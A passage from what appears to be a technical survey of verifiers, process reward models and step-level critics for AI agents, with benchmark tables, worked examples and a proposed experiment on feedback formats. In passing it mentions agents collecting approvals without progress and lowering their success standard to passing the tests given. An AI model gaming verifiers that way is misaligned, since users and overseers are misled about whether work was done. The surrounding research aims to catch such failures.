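| Procedure | Successes approved | Failures caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with reasoning | 90% | 47% | 65% |
| Description and verdict in one call | 90% | 49% | 66% |
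| Description first, with almost the same prompt | 85% | 67% | 74% |
| Description first, with its own prompt | 84% | 71% | 76% |

Writing the description before seeing the attempt raised the share of caught failures by 18 to 22 percentage points, while adding it to the same call made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the timing matters more than the extra text.

The improvement carried over to live tasks. When an agent declared a web task finished, the verifier could reject the result and send written feedback. The agent succeeded on 45% of tasks without a verifier, 46% with the ordinary verifier and 54% with the one that wrote its description first. This stricter verifier wrongly rejected successful results on 7.4% of all tasks, but only 0.8% of all tasks went from success to failure after the agent's extra work.

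A step verifier can use the same approach, because the instruction and the starting page are available before the first action. WebArbiter instead writes its criteria when it already has both candidate actions. A general tendency to approve matters less there, because the verifier has to choose one of the two. Its criteria can still justify a poor choice.

### When scores are combined

Combining several judgments into one number can introduce errors even if each judgment is reasonable. Suppose a failed attempt has 19 steps that score 0.9 and one fatal step that scores 0.1. Its average is 0.86, which is higher than that of a successful attempt whose steps all score 0.8. Using the lowest score would catch the fatal step but, like a fixed stopping threshold, would penalise long successful attempts.

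A formula can also change the verdict on an action that hasn't changed. Shang and colleagues calculate

final score = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score),

and count an action as good from 0.5 upwards. Suppose an action is useful but inefficient, which earns 0.6. In a group that scores 1.0, its final score is 0.6 and it counts as good. In a group that scores 0.8, its final score is 0.492 and it counts as bad.

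Averaging the scores of the candidate actions at one step also loses information. Five actions that all score 0.6 have the same average as five that score 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If the scores are right, the agent has an excellent option only in the second case.

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of this information. A small model does most of the work and hands difficult steps to a larger one. The small model proposes five actions, and a simple verifier scores them. A learned router receives the mean, spread, highest and lowest of these scores, along with the small model's uncertainty and its position in the task. From these, the router estimates the risk that the attempt will fail if the small model continues.

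The table compares this router with fixed rules based on the same verifier. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of steps handed to the larger model, averaged over four small models.

| Method | Python problems (HumanEval+) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Command-line tasks (TerminalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 91.9% / 0% | 64.6% / 0% | 81.1% / 0% |
| Fixed rules | 97.4% / 26.6% | 98.4% / 99.9% | 95.0% / 66.0% |
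| Learned router | 94.3% / 0.6% | 98.2% / 41.7% | 93.3% / 33.9% |
| Larger model only | 98.8% / 100% | 98.7% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% |

On the household tasks, the fixed rules handed over almost every step, while the router did about as well handing over fewer than half. On the other two benchmarks, the router made fewer calls but also completed fewer tasks. The router also uses information besides the verifier's scores, so its advantage isn't due only to combining those scores better.

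Hemadri and colleagues also removed some of the router's inputs. For one small model, removing the verifier's scores cut success on the household tasks from about 98% to 62.6%, although the router still handed over a fifth of the steps. Removing the measures of the model's uncertainty cut success to the same level. They didn't retrain the router, so the results show that it relied on both kinds of information, but not whether it could have learned to work with only one.

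The router's training data labels every step of a failed attempt as risky, including the good steps. A high output therefore means that the attempt is likely to fail, but it is easy to misread as a sign that the latest action caused the problem.

### Scores that report their own uncertainty

Two verifiers can both return a score of 0.8 on very different grounds. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with BetaPRM, a verifier that scores step-by-step solutions to problems with images and estimates how reliable each score is.

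The uncertainty begins in the training labels. To label a step, software samples 16 continuations of the solution and counts how many reach the right answer. If the true chance is 50%, the observed share has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so the same step could easily get 0.4 or 0.6. Ordinary training treats the observed share as exact. BetaPRM instead predicts a distribution over the chance of success, with mean μ and concentration c, and learns to make the observed count likely. The uncertainty of the score is

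σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (c + 1)).

For a score of 0.8, σ is 0.18 if c is 4 and 0.04 if c is 99.

Li and colleagues choose among 16 solutions by averaging the scores of each solution's steps and subtracting a penalty for uncertain steps. Compared with an ordinary verifier, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The largest gain was from about 33.3% to 36.7%. The two methods differ in both training and selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

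The estimate can also save computation. The software samples a few solutions and stops if the low end of the best one's score range is above the high end of every rival's. Suppose the best solution scores 0.80 ± 0.05 and its closest rival 0.72 ± 0.04. The ranges overlap, because 0.75 is less than 0.76, so the software goes back to a weak or uncertain step in the rival solution and samples new continuations from there. This method used up to a third fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions and was more accurate.

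BetaPRM's uncertainty doesn't cover a change of agent. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a score's error into two parts:

score − true chance for the new model = (score − true chance for the training model) + (true chance for the training model − true chance for the new model).

When a weaker model continues the solutions, the last part tends to be positive and the verifier is too optimistic. Qiao and colleagues found this bias on familiar problems and a larger bias on unfamiliar ones.

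Such a bias can affect rankings as well as thresholds. Suppose a strong agent succeeds 90% of the time after taking a shortcut and 85% of the time on the longer route, while a weak agent succeeds 40% and 70% of the time. A verifier that has learned the strong agent's success rates perfectly will rank the shortcut higher and steer the weak agent to the route where it succeeds less often.

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, combines several scoring models. It estimates how reliable each model is for the step in question, gives more weight to those with higher estimates, and then shifts weight towards the lower scores. For example, if two equally reliable models return 0.9 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.70, but a moderate caution setting lowers the combined score to about 0.61. The researchers report more accurate step scores and better selection on reasoning problems with images.

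These experiments don't show that either method helps an agent choose clicks or commands. BayesianPRM also relies on disagreement among its scoring models to lower the combined score. If they all return 0.9 because they learned from the same strong model or misread the same date, the combined score is still 0.9.

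## What makes a step evaluation useful?

A step evaluation is most useful when it flags errors that affect the result and gives the agent information it doesn't already have. Neither property depends on how long or finely graded the evaluation is, and experiments can test each one separately.

### Errors that have consequences

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CUAStepBench, the set of fully labelled attempts on which Shang and colleagues also tested their critic. It covers 278 tasks and 5,634 steps. Annotators marked a step as an error only if it harmed the final result or a later step used its wrong result. If the hotel agent selects April instead of March, the step counts as an error if the agent goes on to compare April prices, but not if it corrects the month before searching.

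A gate could use the same criterion to avoid needless interruptions. The expected cost of executing a doubtful action is

P(wrong) × P(not corrected in time) × cost of the consequence.

Suppose again that a bad step causes a loss of 10 units and another proposal causes a loss of 2. If a date has a 40% chance of being wrong and the agent would miss the mistake 10% of the time, the expected loss from executing the action is 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.4, so the gate should let it through. If an irreversible booking has a 40% chance of breaking the user's instructions, the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the gate should request another proposal. A score that measures only the chance of an error would be the same for both actions.

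The difficulty is that the annotators could see what happened next, while a gate has to predict it. Models find these errors hard to identify even when they see the whole attempt:

| Verifier | Model | Flagged steps that were errors | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0 |
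| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is low if either is low. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* explains that accuracy would be misleading here because errors are rare. Only about 500 steps are errors, so a verifier that approved every step would be about 91% accurate without finding any errors.

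These tasks are harder to judge than average because Wan and colleagues kept those on which an earlier version of their system gave uncertain results. Wan and colleagues don't report how well a second person could reproduce the step labels, so the best achievable F1 is unknown.

### What a third label adds

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, use three labels instead of two. People labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at question-answering, research and tool-use tasks:

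- +1 means that the step is correct and advances the task.
- 0 means that the step is reasonable but has little or no effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- −1 means that the step is wrong or harmful. Repeating a failed action without changing anything usually falls into this group.

With only two labels, harmless exploration has to count as either good or bad. If it counts as bad, a gate will stop the agent from looking things up. If it counts as good, an agent can collect approvals without making progress.

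A finer scale doesn't necessarily solve this, because a middle score can mean two things. Opening the cancellation policy on the hotel site might score 0.5 because it is harmless but completes nothing. Clicking a rate might also score 0.5 because the verifier assigns a 50% chance that the rate is refundable. The first action is safe to execute, while the second has an expected penalty of 5 if the penalty for a mistake is 10. Labeling the policy page 0 separates the two cases.

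Models assign the three labels with moderate accuracy. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. Based on the published counts, always answering +1 would match roughly 63%. Gemini identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of attempts.

The neutral label was the hardest for both models whose errors Fan and colleagues examined in detail, and they often labelled neutral steps +1. A gate that blocks only −1 would execute the action either way, so the error matters little there. It matters more in best-of-N selection, where a harmless detour could tie with a step that advances the task. Only about 5% of the steps are neutral, so a model can have high overall accuracy and still label them badly.

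After a step is labelled −1, every later step that relies on the mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. The Universal Verifier avoids these repeated deductions, but they may help in choosing between attempts because they penalise mistakes that the agent never repaired.

Fan and colleagues tested this on eight finished attempts per question from GAIA. The software kept the attempts that a model expected to succeed and used the step labels to choose among them. When the model judged each step independently instead of carrying mistakes forward, accuracy changed as follows:

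| Model judging the steps | Mistakes carried forward | Steps judged independently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the changes amount to seven fewer correct answers, three fewer, and two more. Carrying mistakes forward may help only when the model can reliably identify which steps depend on them.

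### Checks that the verifier actually runs

A verifier can get information that the agent lacks by testing the agent's work. In *AdaPRA*, Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026) built such a verifier for agents that enter data science competitions on Kaggle. Every 10 or 20 turns, a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the agent's work with a checklist. The reviewer can read the agent's files and write small programs to test them, but it can't change the files.

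In one competition, the agent had to recognise spoken commands in 158,538 audio clips. A wrong file path made every clip load as silence, so the agent's model classified all of them as "unknown". The problem was not visible in the record of the agent's actions. The reviewer examined the predictions, found identical probabilities for every clip and traced them to the wrong path, which the agent then fixed.

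The instructions allow the reviewer to cite a check only after running it and recording the result. Naik and colleagues also tested a reviewer that used the same model and starting checklist but could only read files. The table shows the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts on 38 easier and 54 harder competitions.

| Reviewer | Easier competitions | Harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
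| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Reads files only | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| Reads files and runs checks | 69.0 | 36.1 |

Running checks added 6.0 and 4.3 points. This is good evidence that a checklist works better when the verifier can test its items, although only the gain on the easier competitions was statistically significant. The gains fell to 3.2 and 1.2 points when scores were averaged over all five attempts instead of taken from the best one. The experiment removed the reviewer's ability to run code, so it doesn't show how much the rule about citing checks contributes by itself.

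Running code is not enough to make a reviewer useful. When Naik and colleagues replaced their reviewer with DataPRM, a model that also runs code and scores each step 0, 0.5 or 1, the percentiles fell to 54.6 and 23.1, below the results with no reviewer. DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters and judges single steps without a checklist, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

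### Returning a counterexample

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier runs checks to give the agent evidence against its own claims. While working, the agent submits claims such as "this function handles every valid input". The verifier turns each claim into conditions, tests them in the background and returns any refutation, including a counterexample, with the agent's next call. A failed check can refute a claim only if the check is conclusive. If a check can't run, the claim remains unverified.

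For the agent's final claim, the verifier instead uses a separate model call to list what the task requires, based only on the instruction and the initial state of the files. This keeps the agent from lowering the standard to something it has already achieved, such as passing the tests it was given.

In the experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna ran with and without the verifier, which used the same model. FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems, and CyberGym tests whether agents can reproduce security flaws in software.

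| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Only without | Only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 6 | 16 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 | 3 | 11 |

Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the verifier and 9 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.1%. The results for the individual benchmarks are less certain, with corresponding chances of 25% for FrontierMath, 5% for Terminal-Bench and 6% for CyberGym.

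The verifier may have interfered on the nine tasks that only the unaided agent solved, or the difference may be due to chance. Each version ran only once per task, so the results can't show which.

It is also unclear how much the counterexamples contributed. The verifier made the runs take about ten times as long. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, it also made the agent continue if it tried to stop without a certificate, up to three times per final claim. Sun and colleagues didn't test an agent that got the same extra time or was simply told to keep trying.

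One FrontierMath problem provides more direct evidence. The agent's first final answer was the same wrong value with and without the verifier. It differed from the correct answer by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical comparison to detect. The verifier refuted the answer with a mathematical argument, and the agent then corrected it.

Executed checks can also mislead if they test the wrong thing. When the same system judged finished attempts, it approved a failed database repair after comparing the result with the agent's own repaired database. It rejected a successful video-processing program because the program imported a standard module that the task hadn't listed. A stronger verifier model also made both mistakes.

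### Comparing the screen before and after

When an agent acts through a graphical interface, the screen gives evidence of whether each action had the expected effect. *VisCritic* encodes the screenshots from before and after an action with the same vision model and compares their features to detect clicks that had no effect or opened the wrong element.

A controlled comparison kept the part of the critic that makes the judgment and changed how it assessed the difference between screens:

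| Input to the critic | F1 at verifying actions |
|---|---|
| Text descriptions of the expected change | 66.2 |
| Difference between raw pixels | 70.5 |
| Difference between learned features | 84.6 |

The text critic worked from the expected change rather than the actual one, so the large gap between text and learned features doesn't show that images are better than words. The gap between pixels and learned features is better evidence that extracting the relevant information matters. Loading a page changes many pixels, even if those changes are little help in judging whether the action worked.

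On the hotel site, this method would detect a click that missed its button, but it might still approve the €118 rate because the page would respond as expected. HiViG's marker has the same limit when it shows that a click is on target. To reject the rate, the verifier also needs to compare the refund policy with the instruction.

Adding more screenshots doesn't necessarily help. Wan and colleagues gave CUAJudge the one screenshot needed to determine whether an attempt had succeeded, then added others from the same attempt, and F1 fell from 68 to 61. Adding meaningless images of the same size caused no such drop, so the problem was the competing content, not the length of the input.

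SeekJudge avoids this by keeping a short text record of the attempt and asking questions about one screenshot at a time. Adding these questions raised its F1 on step errors from 38.7 to 45.7 without changing the form of its verdict.

### Giving the agent less

A verifier can check many things without reporting them all. An early version of AdaPRA reported every checklist item. Nearly every report was mostly passed items, and a failure among them had little effect on what the agent did next. Naik and colleagues therefore changed the system to report only relevant items that had probably failed, each with an explanation and a suggested fix.

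They didn't measure how much this change improved results, but the problem it addresses gets worse as reports get longer. On the hotel site, the agent is more likely to change its next action if it sees only a line saying that the selected rate is non-refundable than if that line appears among 18 items that passed.

Frequent feedback can have a similar problem. With one attempt at each of the easier competitions, the agent's average percentile was 48.4 without a reviewer, 52.7 with a review every 5 turns, 56.4 with one every 10 and 49.9 with one every 20. The differences between schedules may partly be chance, but they fit SWE-VERIFIER's finding that comparing candidates at every step was worse than comparing them selectively.

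### Keeping the detail inside the verifier

Detail might also help a verifier reach a better verdict, even if the agent and the selection software never see it. *VisCritic* learns to predict the type of error and the agent's progress, as well as whether each action succeeded. Removing the two extra outputs lowered an agent's success rate on 34 smartphone tasks from 24.8% to 24.1%. That difference is about a quarter of a task per run, too small to show that the extra outputs helped. Removing the check after execution lowered the success rate by 3.4 points, or just over one task.

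The progress labels may be part of the reason. For successful attempts, the label is the step number divided by the total number of steps, so the critic learns to track elapsed steps rather than progress on the task. A more informative label might have helped the critic more.

SeekJudge also assigns each step internally to one of nine classes, such as a completed subgoal, a detour or a missed warning, which software then reduces to correct or wrong. Three classes count as wrong: a wrong action with consequences, a pointless repetition and a false claim that the task is finished. The classes make the binary verdict easier to audit, but Wan and colleagues didn't test whether the model would make fewer mistakes if it gave the verdict directly.

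Agent-as-a-Verifier reduces a long record of claims and checks to one of five verdicts, from "refuted" to "verified". Sun and colleagues compared it with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores attempts on a 20-level scale, using the same underlying model for both. On 36 Terminal-Bench tasks with both successful and failed attempts, Agent-as-a-Verifier selected a successful attempt 30 times and LLM-as-a-Verifier did so 24 times. Most of the 20-level scores were close together, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55.

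This comparison favours the coarser verdicts in two ways. First, it counts a task as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts succeeded, which helps a method that produces ties. Second, LLM-as-a-Verifier normally averages the levels using probabilities that GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't provide. A version that had these probabilities, with a different model, selected about 28 successful attempts. The result still shows that a five-level verdict based on executed checks can compete with a much finer score based on reading the record.

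### An experiment that would isolate the form

To test the form of an evaluation, the judgment behind it has to stay the same. A single verifier could judge each proposed action once and save a probability, a checklist and an explanation. A fixed threshold on the probability would decide whether to reject the action. The versions of the experiment would differ only in what the agent receives after a rejection:

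| Version | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| Retry | Propose another action. |
| Bit | Rejected. |
| Number | Rejected. Score: 0.25. |
| Checklist | Rejected. Right nights: yes. Double room: yes. Free cancellation: no. |
| Text | Rejected. This rate is non-refundable, and the user asked for free cancellation. |
| Shuffled text | Rejected, with an explanation that belongs to another rejected action. |

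After each rejection, the agent would make exactly one new proposal, which the software would execute without another check. This would give every version the same limit on calls to the agent and the verifier at each step. The longer messages would still use more tokens, so the results should include the total cost.

The retry version measures the value of a second try, and the bit measures what the agent gains from knowing that the verifier rejected its action. The shuffled text gives the correct verdict with irrelevant details. If it helps as much as the real explanation, the agent probably benefits from the extra text or from being prompted to reconsider, rather than from the explanation's content. If the agent does worse with the shuffled text than with the bit, it is probably following feedback without checking it.

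The shuffled explanation should be about as long as the original and come from the same website or application, since the agent could easily dismiss an explanation about an unrelated page. Scores and checklists need their own controls, so the software could swap scores between rejected actions or move the "failed" mark to a different checklist item.

Another version could provide only the evidence, such as the line of the refund policy that the verifier read. If this worked as well as the full explanation, the benefit would come from the evidence rather than the critique. Han and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the two.

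Best-of-N selection needs a separate test, because the agent never sees the evaluation. The software could save five candidate actions and choose among them using the binary label, the progress score or the checklist, breaking ties at random. As a control, it could shuffle the scores among the candidates that passed. This would keep the binary labels but remove any information in how the scores rank the passing candidates.

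### How many tasks it would take

The required number of tasks depends on how often two versions get different results on the same task. If they disagree on a share d of tasks and the true difference in success rates is δ, the number of tasks needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one run of each version per task.

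In the experiment with Agent-as-a-Verifier, the two versions disagreed on 25% to 28% of tasks. Two forms of feedback might disagree less often. Zou and colleagues' success rates typically varied by about one point between runs on 500 coding issues, which implies that two runs of the same setup disagree on about 10% of issues. These two rates give the following numbers of tasks:

| Tasks with different results | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
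|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 25% | 780 | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Comparing progress scores, checklists and text with binary labels takes three tests, so keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would require about a third more tasks. At the higher rate of disagreement, a single run on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points or more.

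Repeated runs can replace some of the tasks, but the result then applies only to the tasks that were run. With 500 tasks and 25% disagreement, about ten runs per task and version would be enough to detect a two-point difference on those tasks, and about 40 to detect a one-point difference. Applying the result more widely would require testing more tasks, because feedback may help on some tasks and hurt on others, and rerunning the same 500 doesn't measure how common each kind is elsewhere.

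The experiment would need less computation if every version started from the same point. The software could run each task once until the first rejection, save the state and continue from there with each message. Tasks without a rejection would have the same result in every version, so they would add no random variation to the comparison. If 40% of tasks had a rejection, a two-point difference overall would be a five-point difference among those tasks. If results differed between versions on 25% of those tasks, the experiment would need about 780 tasks with a rejection, or 1,950 in total, instead of 4,900. Only the first rejection would be the same in every version, because the agents would then take different paths and the verifier would judge different actions.

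Errors in the benchmark's check would increase these numbers. Wan and colleagues compared a benchmark's rule-based verdicts with a model's on about 1,000 attempts and found 71 disagreements. A reviewer who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the model in 48 of them, so probably at least about 5% of the rule-based verdicts were wrong. If 5% of results were reversed at random, a true difference of 2 points would appear as 1.8, and detecting it would take almost a quarter more tasks.
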